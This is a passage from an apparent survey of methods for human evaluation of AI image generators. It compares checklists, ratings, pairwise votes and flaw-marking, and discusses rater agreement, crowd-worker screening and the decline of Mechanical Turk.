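- "Yes" always means success, so raters never have to reverse their answers.
- No question depends on taste or repeats another.

Five auditors with doctoral-level training checked 2,962 of these questions and found only 37 that were wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable. Five annotators then made 5,924 checklist decisions about images from four generators, with an alpha of 0.88. This is far higher than in the Mechanical Turk pilot, but the project used its own annotators instead of crowd workers, so the format doesn't explain all of the difference.

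Checklists are slow, since the audited ones averaged about 30 questions per case. They also measure only what their author thought to include, so an image could pass every item and still be one nobody would want. Zheng and colleagues concede that artistic preference, creativity and cultural nuance are hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions.

### The same images in different formats

Researchers can tell whether the format affects the result only by applying several formats to the same images. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, which measured how well images from four generators matched about 2,000 prompts. Raters scored images on a Likert scale, marked each word of the prompt as shown or not, answered yes-or-no questions about the prompt's details, and compared images side by side.

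The ranking of the generators changed with the question format. On prompts from existing collections, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the second-highest average on the Likert scale, just behind the leader, but the lowest of the four on the yes-or-no questions. The Likert result deserves less trust because raters agreed unusually poorly about that generator's images (alpha of 0.36).

Side-by-side comparisons were less consistent than their reputation suggests. Their alpha averaged 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on the other, while the word-by-word format ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 and the yes-or-no questions from 0.57 to 0.75. Raters probably disagreed in part because two generators often matched a prompt about equally well. Comparisons may still work better for judging beauty, which can't be broken into separate items to check.

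Some of the conflict between formats came from the prompts. One was for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and a rater who has never seen it can't judge the image in any format. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts that raters had judged consistently, the formats conflicted less, and they all agreed on the prompts written specially for the project. This filtering also removed some prompts that might have been informative.

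Eldesokey and colleagues tested formats on particular skills. Each test used 30 prompts, three generators and the same six annotators. All six had postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning, so crowd workers would probably agree less with one another. The table gives their alphas for text inside images and for subjects that require outside knowledge, such as landmarks and artistic styles.

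| What raters judged | Format | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | One yes-or-no question | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Lettering | Rating | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Lettering | Each word right or wrong | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, named subjects | Yes-or-no question | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
| Landmarks, styles, named subjects | Yes-or-no question with reference images | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
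| Landmarks, styles, named subjects | Rating with reference images | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

No format is best for everything. If one of the eight words on a shop sign is misspelt, neither yes nor no is a good answer to "Is the text correct?" A rating allows for partial success, and judging each word separately removes most of the room for opinion. For landmarks and styles, the intervals overlap, so the differences are less certain. But resemblance to a style is a matter of degree, and the annotators found yes-or-no answers too rigid for it. For visible flaws, agreement rose most when raters marked the flaws on the image instead of giving a rating.

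These results suggest that a checklist is the best choice when a criterion breaks down into facts, as alignment usually does. A rating with concrete labels suits qualities that vary by degree, especially if the researcher wants to know how far a generator is from real photographs. Pairwise comparison is most useful for matters of taste, or for comparing two generators that are hard to tell apart by their ratings.

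### One question for each criterion

Lee and colleagues asked separate questions about realism, aesthetic appeal and alignment as part of a benchmark called HEIM, with at least 100 images per criterion. The evaluation cost $13,433.55 in total. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $0.02 per answer, based on a wage of $16 an hour, which allows 4.5 seconds for each answer. Workers can form an impression of an image's beauty in that time, but they can hardly check a long prompt against it.

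In their main study, Otani and colleagues asked workers about alignment and fidelity separately, and the ranking of two generators depended on the question. On COCO captions, workers rated LAFITE above GLIDE for alignment (3.73 to 2.96) but below it for fidelity (1.77 to 2.56).

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) applied the same principle to pairwise votes. Visitors to their website saw a set of up to four portraits from each of two unnamed generators, made from a prompt about an occupation such as accountant. They voted separately on bias in the gender and ethnicity of the people shown, on image quality and on how well the portraits matched the prompt, each time choosing one of the generators, "Tie" or "Both are bad". The last option partly fixes a weakness of comparisons, because it shows whether tied sets were both good or both bad.

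A different generator led on each criterion: FLUX.1-dev on image quality, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on matching the prompt, and DALL-E 3 on bias. DALL-E 3 came last on image quality. The site collected only 459 comparisons, an average of about 46 for each pair of generators. The scores for matching the prompt were also close, so Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's lead could easily disappear with more votes. The scores for image quality were much further apart.

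Raters don't always judge alignment separately from image quality. Someone who dislikes a deformed bicycle may mark the image down for alignment, even if the prompt asked only for a bicycle. Guimarães and Perona therefore added a second yes-or-no question about whether the image was of good quality, with well-formed objects. They ignored the answers, because the question was there only to give raters somewhere else to record such complaints. The extra question is sensible and easy to add, but they didn't run a version without it, so nobody knows how much it helped.

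### Layout and choice of images

How a task displays images can affect the answers as much as the wording does. In their survey, Otani and colleagues found that one team displayed every image at 256 pixels square, while others mixed sizes from different generators. Mixing sizes may raise a generator's scores because of its resolution alone. They also found that papers often left out such details. It is safest to show all images at one size, large enough to show the flaws that matter.

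Raters need to see the prompt to judge alignment, and Guimarães and Perona placed it above each image. Hiding the prompt is often better for questions about beauty or realism, because a rater who knows that the prompt asked for a cat may mark down an attractive picture that lacks one. A researcher who wants both kinds of judgement can ask about appearance first, then reveal the prompt and ask about alignment.

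Some tasks include a real photograph for reference, which can help raters who don't know the subject. When Eldesokey and colleagues added three reference images to their questions about landmarks, styles and named subjects, the share of "unsure" answers fell from 63% to 2.5%. But for an ordinary prompt, a reference photograph can mislead raters. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the photograph shows a brown dog running to the left, raters may penalise a good image of a white dog sitting down.

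In side-by-side tasks, the computer should assign the left and right positions at random. If 30% of raters can't decide and always click on the left image, and the rest split evenly, a generator that always appears on the left will win 65% of the votes against an equal opponent. Random placement brings this back to 50%. Raters may also favour a famous company's product if they see its name, so Klassert and colleagues kept the generators anonymous. Zheng and colleagues hid the names and shuffled the order of the images.

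A short delay before answering can discourage careless clicking. Guimarães and Perona hid the answer buttons until each image had been on screen for a moment, and asked people to use that time to study the image and the prompt.

The researcher's choice of images can have a larger effect than any of these details. Guimarães and Perona tested a method that generates four images for each prompt and keeps the one that an automatic scoring model rates highest. This raised the share of Stable Diffusion XL's images that matched their prompts from 53.1% with a single attempt to 68.2%. Selection alone closed more than half of the gap to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which scored 78.7% with a single attempt. A person who picks favourites by hand could produce a similar advantage without reporting it. Otani and colleagues avoided the problem by not screening their images. If selection is part of the product,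 every generator should get the same number of attempts and the same method of selection.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two generators follows prompts better and plans to ask raters, "How good is this image, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)?" One prompt is the earlier example, "a violinist in a red coat playing on a rooftop at dawn, with a black cat asleep in the open violin case". For the indoor portrait with the grey coat and the six-fingered hand, a rater who admires the light may answer 5 and one who counts the fingers may answer 2, but neither is judging how well the image follows the prompt.

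The developer is interested in alignment, which breaks down into facts, so a checklist is the natural replacement. The rater sees the prompt above the image, with the instruction "Judge only what is in the picture, not how attractive or realistic it is." Each question has the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell":

1. Is someone playing a violin?
2. Is the violinist's coat red?
3. Is the violinist on a rooftop?
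4. Is a dawn sky visible?
5. Is there a cat?
6. Is the cat black?
7. Is the cat asleep?
8. Is the cat lying in an open violin case?

The fourth question was harder to write than the others. Raters would have disagreed on "Is it dawn?" because the soft light from the window could belong to any hour. They can check a visible sky, but the instructions should tell them to accept a sunset, which looks the same. A final question, "Are the people and objects well formed?", lets raters report the hand. The developer leaves this question out of the alignment score.

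The indoor portrait gets one "yes" out of eight. The last three questions make no sense without a cat, so the developer has to decide how to count them. Skipping them can penalize an image for including a cat. An image that gets everything right except that it has no cat would score 4 out of 5, or 80%, while one that also includes a cat, but a white one sitting awake beside the case, would score 5 out of 8, or 63%. If the developer counts the unanswerable questions as "no", the first image gets 50% and the second still gets 63%. The cat then accounts for half of the score. A developer who finds this excessive can give its four questions less weight, as long as they fix the weights before collecting any answers.

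## Asking about coherence and visible flaws

The last question on the violinist checklist, "Are the people and objects well formed?", is harder than the eight before it. To answer it properly, a rater has to inspect every hand, strap and shadow in the picture, and missing a single flaw makes the answer wrong. Appeal is much easier to judge because raters can take in colour, light and composition at a glance, and overlooking a detail doesn't make them wrong about whether they like a picture.

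Most flaws are also small. For *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 20 trained annotators outlined the defects in 3,000 flawed images, and over 85% of the defective regions covered less than 5% of the image. In an image 1,024 pixels square, 5% is a square patch about 230 pixels wide. If workers see the image at 256 pixels square, the patch shrinks to about 57 pixels wide.

Raters agree more about some flaws than others. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues had three people score every image and compared each person's scores with the average of the other two. The correlation was 0.64 for visible artifacts, 0.55 for aesthetic quality and 0.50 for coherence, which here means logical consistency.

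Some judgements also require knowledge of the thing depicted, which written criteria can only partly replace. In the 2026 study *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, a researcher who had run workshops with community members judged whether 50 images of a guide cane and 50 of a Braille notetaker were appropriate. A colleague who had not met the community applied the same written criteria. Their verdicts matched on 88% of the notetaker images but only 64% of the cane images, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses.

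### Types of incoherence

Kamali and colleagues sorted the flaws in generated pictures of people into five groups: anatomy, style, function, physics, and social and cultural plausibility. Stylistic flaws such as waxy skin make a picture look less like a photograph, but its parts can still fit together. The table therefore leaves out style and divides function and physics further, giving six types.

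| Type | Example | What the rater has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | A woman in a group photo has an abnormally long neck | The number, shape and proportions of body parts |
| Object structure | A backpack strap merges into a denim jacket | Where each object ends, and whether it could work |
| Perspective, shadow and scale | Shadows in one scene point in different directions | Where the light comes from, and how large things really are |
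| Physical relations | A lamp floats in the air | What holds each object up |
| Text | The lettering on a shirt is unreadable | Every word, letter by letter |
| Scene logic | Two soldiers of the same army wear different flags and the wrong hats | The customs of the place and period |

Raters may need extra information to judge errors of scale. In one example from *GenScale* (Li, Whitton and colleagues, 2026), a smartphone is far too large for the penguin beside it. Few people know how tall a penguin is, so the researchers gave nine raters the real length of each object. The raters judged 527 pairs of objects on a five-point scale from severely undersized to severely oversized. They reached an alpha of 0.617, even though they still had to allow for distance from the camera and for partly hidden objects.

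### Flaws that people overlook

Kamali and colleagues labelled the flaws in 218 of their harder generated images, each of which was identified as generated in fewer than 80% of answers. Average accuracy was about 65% for images with anatomical, stylistic or functional flaws alike. But accuracy was close to chance (40% to 60%) on 32.8% of the images with functional flaws, compared with 21.4% of those with anatomical flaws. Only 54% of answers identified a picture containing a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings as generated, while 84% correctly identified a picture of three students with malformed fingers.

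More viewing time helped most with functional flaws. Accuracy on those images was 55% after one second and 60% after five. Between one second and unlimited time, it improved by 18%, compared with 11% for anatomical and stylistic flaws. On one image, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty. Crowdworkers paid to answer within a few seconds will therefore mostly detect bad hands and odd textures, and will miss many objects that could not work.

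People also mentioned bodies more than objects when they explained why an image looked generated. Anatomy came up in 61% of the visitors' comments and functional flaws in 21%, although the researchers found functional flaws more often than anatomical ones in the 218 labelled images (58.7% against 51.4%). The comparison is imperfect because the comments also covered easier images, some with glaring anatomical errors, and an AI model sorted the comments into themes. But it fits the accuracy figures, and Sheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in quality scores, which were lowest for images with flawed bodies or faces. A developer who fixed anatomical flaws but left functional ones could therefore get scores that are too high.

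Errors in shadows are especially hard to spot. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an experiment in which Farid and Bravo showed people computer-made scenes of simple geometric shapes. Observers caught almost every error when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance when the light positions differed only subtly. In the seven experiments in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, people also had a limited ability to tell consistent scenes from inconsistent ones, and how well they did depended to some degree on the size of the error. The paper links this to research suggesting that people form only a sparse picture of a scene, although it seems detailed to them.

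When the majority decides whether an image has a flaw, adding raters can make a subtle flaw less likely to be recorded. Suppose that 30% of people notice a wrong shadow. With five raters, a majority will report it about 16% of the time. With 21 raters, the figure falls to about 3%. A researcher looking for subtle flaws should count how many raters reported one in each image and inspect the reported images again, even if most raters reported nothing.

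Crowd workers find it harder to name a flaw than to notice it. In *Prediction of Scene Plausibility* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers judged 210 images and recognised implausible scenes with 92% accuracy, but had more trouble identifying the kind of implausibility. The researchers discarded about 70% of the answers because workers failed an obvious check image, so the 92% applies to attentive workers. It is probably better to ask a crowd whether something is wrong and where, and have someone with training classify the flaw.

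### The Rapidata benchmark

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, asked a very large crowd about coherence. They used four generators to make four images each for 282 prompts, 4,512 images in total, and paired every image with the 12 that the other generators had made from the same prompt. Each of the 27,072 pairs received 26 votes on each of style, coherence and alignment, for a total of more than 2 million votes.

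The style question was "Which image do you prefer?" The coherence question was "Which image is more plausible to exist and has fewer odd or impossible-looking ..." Only voters judging alignment saw the prompt.

Both researchers work for Rapidata, an annotation company that reaches people through mobile apps. Each person saw up to three tasks in a row, in their phone's language. In total, 144,292 people from 145 countries took part. A session of style or coherence questions lasted 12.5 seconds on average, so a voter who answered three had about four seconds for each pair of images. Given what Kamali and colleagues found about viewing time, these votes probably reflect obvious flaws much more than subtle ones.

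The scores in the table add up to 100 for each criterion. The estimated share of comparisons in which one generator beats another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores.

| Generator | Style | Coherence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

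Flux.1 led on all three criteria. DALL-E 3 was second on style and last on coherence, and Stable Diffusion was the reverse. A single question about preference would not have shown this reversal. The two were close on coherence, though, where Stable Diffusion's expected share of votes against DALL-E 3 is 24.09 / (24.09 + 22.92), or about 51%.

A mistake in the data makes that narrow lead doubtful. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen discovered afterwards that 19 of Stable Diffusion's prompts had been corrupted and produced bland or senseless images. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of the comparisons, which they consider negligible. But Stable Diffusion appears in half of all pairs, so 19 prompts out of 282 should affect about 3.4% of all comparisons and 6.7% of Stable Diffusion's own. Depending on how people voted on those images, its share could be off by about three points in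 either direction, which is more than its lead over DALL-E 3.

Hiding the prompt from coherence voters created another problem, because a generator could do well by ignoring a difficult request. Rapidata's *Finding the subjective truth*, a blog post about the benchmark, gives this as a possible reason for Stable Diffusion's good result. When the prompt asked for a sign with the word "Diffusion", Stable Diffusion made a realistic picture but ignored the request entirely.

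A generator may be penalised for following a strange prompt. One prompt was "A pizza cooking an oven", and only DALL-E 3 depicted the pizza as the cook. A voter who had to choose the image "more plausible to exist" had good reason to reject that image. DALL-E 3's last place may therefore be partly due to its following odd prompts more closely. Sheng and colleagues avoided this problem by showing annotators the prompt, which let them tell a deliberate oddity from a defect.

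Rapidata sells access to its voters, so the researchers had a commercial interest in presenting fast votes on phones as a sound way to evaluate generators. They describe the crowd's size and diversity in detail but do not compare its coherence votes with a careful inspection of the same images. The benchmark is good evidence of which pictures look odd to people at first sight, but much weaker evidence of which generator makes fewer errors.

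### Marking flaws on the image

Raters can also point out what is wrong with an image. Researchers then know what lowered its score and can check whether several people noticed the same flaw.

Liang and colleagues had raters click on every implausible spot in about 18,000 images. Each click stood for a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. On a square image, one disk covers about 0.8% of the area, so a few clicks are enough to cover a deformed hand. The researchers chose points over boxes because points were much faster to place. Three people marked each image, and the average of their disks formed a map with the highest values where all three had clicked.

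The 27 raters had more preparation than ordinary crowd workers. They trained with guidelines that gave 4 to 10 examples for every definition. The project took about 3,000 hours, or roughly 200 seconds per person per image, including four ratings and a check of the prompt's wording. Even so, the raters marked faces and hands more than necessary. Those areas did contain more flaws, but Liang and colleagues suspected that people also naturally pay more attention to them, and they gave frequent feedback to make the raters less fussy.

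*Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes how Rapidata repeated the exercise with ordinary app users. In about five days, 152,684 people gave 1.5 million responses on some 13,000 images. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, Rapidata's coherence question included the instruction to "look closely" for "weird errors, like senseless or malformed objects, incomprehensible details, or visual glitches". At least 21 people rated each image from 1 to 5. The company got the best results when 5 meant the most errors, and it reversed the scale afterwards so that 5 meant coherent.

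People marked flaws only in images with an average rating below 3.8, and each person could tap up to three places. This cutoff saves effort on clean images but can miss flaws that few people notice. If 15 of 21 raters see nothing wrong and give an image a 5, while six spot a malformed object and give it a 2, the average is 4.1 and nobody is asked to mark the object. The resulting maps are therefore better for studying conspicuous flaws than for estimating how many flaws a generator makes.

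Taps also work poorly for marking large areas or missing objects. One prompt asked for three cats and a dog, and the image had too few cats and an extra dog. Raters had no obvious place to tap, and most chose the dog in the foreground. Kuhlmann-Joergensen suggests letting people draw on the image instead, which would help with large areas but not with missing objects.

In *EditRefiner* (2026), trained annotators draw a box around the whole flawed object and place at least one disk on the exact spot of the flaw, so a researcher can tell, for example, that a hand is damaged and where. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues had an AI model list the objects that should appear in each image, and raters ticked any that were missing or distorted. They also used software to divide each image into segments, so raters could select a flawed area without outlining it.

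Researchers must then decide what to do with a flaw that only one person marked. Averaging, as Liang and colleagues did, gives such a flaw a low value. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), 12 annotators outlined 18,202 flaws in 3,337 images, more than five per image, under a protocol that prioritized completeness over consensus. Sheng and colleagues had a panel of three discard unreasonable marks and combine all the others. This takes more work, but it can keep what one careful rater noticed without accepting every false alarm, so it is the best of these options for small or technical flaws.

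### Brushing over flaws compared with rating them

Eldesokey and colleagues compared marking flaws with rating images. They used 30 prompts for subjects likely to produce flaws, such as people, vehicles and lettering, and generated images with FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo. Six annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts. The same six also brushed over every area that looked flawed, and the share of pixels they covered was the image's score.

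Alpha was 0.39 for the ratings (95% interval 0.27 to 0.50) and 0.82 for the brush (0.56 to 0.89). Agreement on the brush scores stabilised with about four annotators, while agreement on the ratings was still unstable with six. This is strong evidence in favour of marking, but the format may not explain the whole difference, because the brush task covered only flaws while the rating combined realism with the absence of flaws. A picture with photographic skin and a bad hand could reasonably be rated 2 or 4.

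The paper also reports that "extreme disagreement" fell from 62.2% of images to 0%, but this drop is much less impressive than it looks. An image counts as extreme disagreement if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least 40% of the scoring range. On the 1-to-5 scale, a two-point difference is enough, such as a 2 and a 4. If the brush score is the share of marked pixels, one person would have to mark at least 40 percentage points more of the whole image than another.

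That is nearly impossible when most flaws cover less than 5% of an image. If one annotator brushes over a flaw of that size and the other five see nothing wrong, they disagree completely about whether the image is flawed, but their scores differ by only five points. In a later evaluation of four generators by the same team, the artifact scores imply that annotators marked between 0.2% and 0.5% of the pixels on average. The arithmetic would produce a result of 0% even if the annotators had disagreed about most of the flaws.

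Alpha is a better measure because it accounts for how much the scores vary from image to image, but a few badly damaged pictures can inflate it. Suppose two people judge ten images. On one, both mark 20% of the picture. On each of the other nine, one person marks 1% and the other marks nothing. They disagree about whether nine of the ten images have any flaw, yet the usual alpha for numerical scores, which squares the differences, is 0.99. Scoring by the percentage marked also ignores location, so two people who mark equal areas in opposite corners count as agreeing perfectly.

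None of this shows that the annotators really disagreed. Eldesokey and colleagues overlaid the brush marks, and the resulting maps show strong agreement on clear defects. Annotators differed mainly over how far a flaw extended and whether reflections or compression marks counted. Measuring how much the marked areas overlap would quantify agreement more fairly than the 0% figure does.

The same arithmetic makes generators hard to tell apart. The four scored 0.995, 0.996, 0.997 and 0.998 for artifacts, where 1 means no marked pixels, and the researchers concluded that recent generators have largely closed the gap in suppressing low-level flaws. But an extra finger that covers 0.1% of a picture lowers the score by only 0.001, however disturbing it looks. And although the four scores are close, annotators marked roughly two and a half times as much area on the worst generator's images as on the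 best one's.

For lettering, the team had annotators judge each requested word as right or wrong. Annotators could also mark gaps between words where unrequested text appeared. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of marked gaps, divided by the number of requested words, with a minimum of zero. If a sign should read "fresh bread baked here every day", and the generator misspells one word and inserts an extra one, the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 67%.

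Alpha for the individual words and gaps was 0.96. The rate of extreme disagreement was 28.75% with a yes-or-no question, 18.75% with ratings and 3.9% with the word-by-word score. The threshold again affects the formats differently, because any disagreement on a yes-or-no question is extreme, while two people can differ on two words of the bread sign without reaching the 40% threshold. The alphas are more trustworthy, and they also support judging each word separately.

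The reference pictures for landmarks, artistic styles and named subjects came from an automatic search. These pictures nearly eliminated "unsure" answers but improved agreement between annotators much less. Annotators without a background in art could still struggle to match a style, because they did not know which features of the brushwork or composition to compare.

Eldesokey and colleagues kept the instructions short to imitate a crowd study, but their six annotators were trained specialists, not crowd workers. A crowd would probably overlook more flaws and mark more harmless oddities. Even the specialists could not tell which parts to mark on a chair whose legs overlapped. The brush also does not fully capture missing objects or parts.

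### One image judged in three ways

Suppose a generator now follows the violinist prompt closely. The violinist plays on a rooftop at dawn in a red coat, and a black cat sleeps in the open case. The image is 1,000 pixels square and has three flaws. Her bow hand has six fingers, her violin has three strings instead of four, and her shadow falls to the left while the chimney's falls to the right. Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the image. Ana looks at the scene as a whole, Ben studies the hands, and Chloe also checks the light.

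**Global rating.** Raters answer the question "How free of errors is this image, from 1 to 5?" Ana gives it a 5, Ben a 3 and Chloe a 2, for an average of 3.3. The average reflects how serious the problems seemed, but a developer can't tell from it whether to work on hands or shadows. A different image with a garbled shop sign could get the same score.

**Checklist.** The raters answer four questions: whether the hands and faces are normal, whether the objects are complete, whether the shadows are consistent and whether everything has support. The first question prompts Ana to look at the hand, so all three raters report its flaw. Nobody counts the strings. Chloe reports a problem with the shadows, but the other two outvote her. The image passes three of the four questions and scores 75%.

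With the **brush mask**, Ana marks nothing, Ben covers the whole hand (0.8% of the picture), and Chloe covers only the extra finger (0.1%) and the chimney's shadow (6%). The average marked area is 2.3%, and 2 points of that come from the shadow, which only Chloe noticed. Nobody can mark the missing string, because there is nothing to brush over.

| | Global rating | Checklist | Brush mask |
|---|---|---|---|
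| Extra finger | Lowers two scores, without explanation | Reported by all three | Marked by two |
| Missing string | Lost | Lost, unless a question asks for the number of strings | Lost |
| Inconsistent shadows | Lower one score, without explanation | Outvoted | Marked by one, but dominate the total |
| Position of the flaws | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Type of flaw | Lost | Kept | Lost, unless raters add a label |
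| Seriousness | Roughly kept | Lost | Replaced by size |

Ana's and Chloe's ratings differ by three points, which counts as extreme disagreement under the rule Eldesokey and colleagues used. Their brush scores differ by 6.1 percentage points, which is far from counting as extreme, even though one of them found no flaws and the other found two.

A combined task would keep more information. Raters would answer the checklist, mark the spot for every "no" and say whether the flaw is minor or serious. A second person would then check each marked flaw, and the researcher would count the confirmed flaws instead of adding up pixels. In this example, the hand and the shadows would both be counted. The string would still need its own question, written by someone who knows that a violin has four strings.

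## Recruiting raters and screening out bad answers

A worker who clicks without looking at the violinist's hand gives a useless answer, however precise the question, and piece rates reward that kind of haste. Some workers also lack the English to follow a long prompt, and some "workers" are scripts that fill in forms automatically. Researchers can guard against these problems in seven steps:

1. Choose a source of raters, such as a paid panel, an annotation company or a group of students.
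2. Set entry conditions, such as a minimum age, a country of residence or a record of approved work.
3. Show newcomers some practice examples, then give them a short qualification task with known answers.
4. Plant test questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers the researcher already knows.
5. Cap the number of tasks per person, so that nobody's taste dominates the result.
6. Record how long each answer takes.
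7. Decide which answers to exclude before seeing any results.

### How entry conditions changed the scores

Otani and colleagues measured the effect of entry conditions directly. They posted the concretely worded version of their pilot task, with its real photographs and Stable Diffusion images, under four different sets of conditions on the same day, and collected three ratings for each image. Every worker had to be over 18 and willing to see potentially offensive content. The other conditions were:

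- **Experience:** more than 5,000 completed tasks, with at least 99% approved.
- **Location:** the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand.
- **Skill:** a pass on a test of three simple questions about judging image quality and matching images to text.
- **Masters:** a status that Amazon gave to workers it considered good, under criteria that Otani and colleagues call unclear.

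| Conditions | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location and skill | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The raters screened only for experience worked fastest, agreed least and gave the generated images by far the highest scores. They scored the generated images 1.16 points higher than the Masters did, but the real photographs only 0.20 higher, which narrowed the gap between real and generated images from 1.93 points to 0.97. If inattention had only added random error, the averages would have stayed about the same.

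These numbers fit a simple model in which 51% of the ratings come from people who judge as the Masters did and the other 49% come from people who click 5 every time. The generated images then average 0.51 × 2.65 + 0.49 × 5 = 3.80, and the photographs average 0.51 × 4.58 + 0.49 × 5 = 4.79, both within 0.01 of the real results. This doesn't prove that half the ratings were automatic, because people who glanced at each image and found it fairly realistic could produce similar averages. But it shows why careless raters raise the scores of bad images most, since a photograph that would otherwise score 4.58 has little room to rise.

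Careless raters also make generators harder to tell apart. Under the same model, a true difference of 0.5 points between two generators would be measured as about 0.25.

The location condition made the largest difference, although workers could get around it with a VPN, a service that disguises where a computer is. Otani and colleagues describe this as common practice. The skill test improved agreement on alignment but not on fidelity, and it slowed the collection of ratings by reducing the number of available workers. The results in the last three rows are too close to show which group was best, since each comes from one run with one generator. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that an approval rate of 99% is not enough by itself.

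### Planting test questions

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, hid ten test questions among ordinary questions about real and generated faces. They chose cases obvious enough for any diligent worker to get right and repeated each one in the same task. Workers had to get at least eight of the ten right and answer at least eight the same way both times. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got fewer than eight right.

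Someone who guesses on two-option questions has a 5.5% chance of matching at least eight of ten known answers. The chance of giving the same answer on at least eight of ten repeated questions is also 5.5%, so only about 0.3% of guessers would pass both tests. The accuracy test is needed alongside the repeats because a worker who clicks "fake" every time is perfectly consistent. That worker fails the accuracy test only if at least three of its ten images are real.

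*GANalyze* had a looser rule but applied it to every series of 100 pairs. Workers who spotted fewer than 65% of the 20 deliberately poor fakes could not continue, and the researchers dropped the series they failed from the analysis. Someone guessing at random would pass one series about 13% of the time and two in a row less than 2% of the time.

The test questions must be easy. If a careful worker has a 95% chance of getting each one right, only about 1% of careful workers will score below eight out of ten. If subtler questions lower that chance to 80%, about a third will. The researcher would then be selecting for skill at spotting flaws as well as for attention, as HYPE's entry test did on purpose. That is reasonable when the goal is to find subtle flaws, but it would mislead a study of what ordinary people notice.

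A good test question for an alignment study might show a blue boat with the prompt "a red car". One for a coherence study could show a portrait with an arm growing out of the head. Some test images should be photographs without flaws, so that a worker who reports a flaw in every image also fails.

### Caps, response times and exclusions

Otani and colleagues capped each worker at 40 tasks in the pilot and 250 in the main study, so the main study's 15,000 tasks still required at least 60 workers. *GANalyze* allowed each worker up to 17 series, or 1,700 pairs.

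Maluleke and colleagues collected three answers to each of about 50,000 questions from only 59 workers, an average of roughly 2,500 answers per person. The workers consistently rated faces they perceived as white higher in quality than faces they perceived as Black, in both real and generated images. The researchers list their reliance on human judges as one possible cause, but they didn't collect the workers' demographics, so nobody can check whether the preference depended on who the workers were.

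Response times help to identify careless workers, as the medians in the filter experiment suggest, but they are easy to misread. Otani and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next, and many submissions had unnatural timing, apparently because of automation tools that workers commonly use to manage their tasks. It is better to time each answer from the moment the image appears. Even then, some people are just quick, so it is safer to consider speed together with failed test questions than to exclude people for speed alone.

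Researchers should write down the exclusion rule before collecting any answers. Suppose a developer's new generator wins 50% of votes against a rival with all raters included, 53% without the raters who failed any test question, and 48% without those who failed at least two. Both rules are defensible, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its own generator win. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publicly filing a dated plan before it begins.

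Otani and colleagues also suggest removing raters who agree poorly with the others. This is risky for images with subtle flaws. In the violinist example, Chloe was the only one of three raters who noticed that the shadows fell in different directions. A filter based on agreement could remove her, which would make the remaining answers look more reliable by excluding the rater who noticed the flaw.

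### The decline of Mechanical Turk

Doubts about Mechanical Turk's workers predate chatbots. Moss's *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* traces the crisis in online data quality to a "bot scare" on the platform in 2018. Researchers then disagreed about whether bots or careless people had given the bad answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper concluded that less than 3% of the responses in its sample came from humans, but later papers attributed most poor answers to people.

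Chatbots added a new problem, because workers can use them to produce their answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) overgeneralises this to up to 46% of the platform's workers using AI for their tasks. The estimate covers one writing task, and Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far it applies to tasks less suited to language models.

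The incentive for raters to use a chatbot probably applies only partly to judging images. A chatbot can write in seconds a summary that would take a person several minutes, but clicking on the better of two images is faster than uploading them and asking for an opinion. A chatbot saves more time on a long checklist, or when a script uses it to complete hundreds of tasks unattended.

By mid-2025, Mechanical Turk had become much less reliable. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on the rival platform Prolific. All of them lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin suspected 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group and 8% of the Prolific group of using a language model, based mainly on signs of copying and pasting and on what participants admitted. They also found that 40.8% of the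 Mechanical Turk group and nobody in the Prolific group had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some Mechanical Turk participants were working together.

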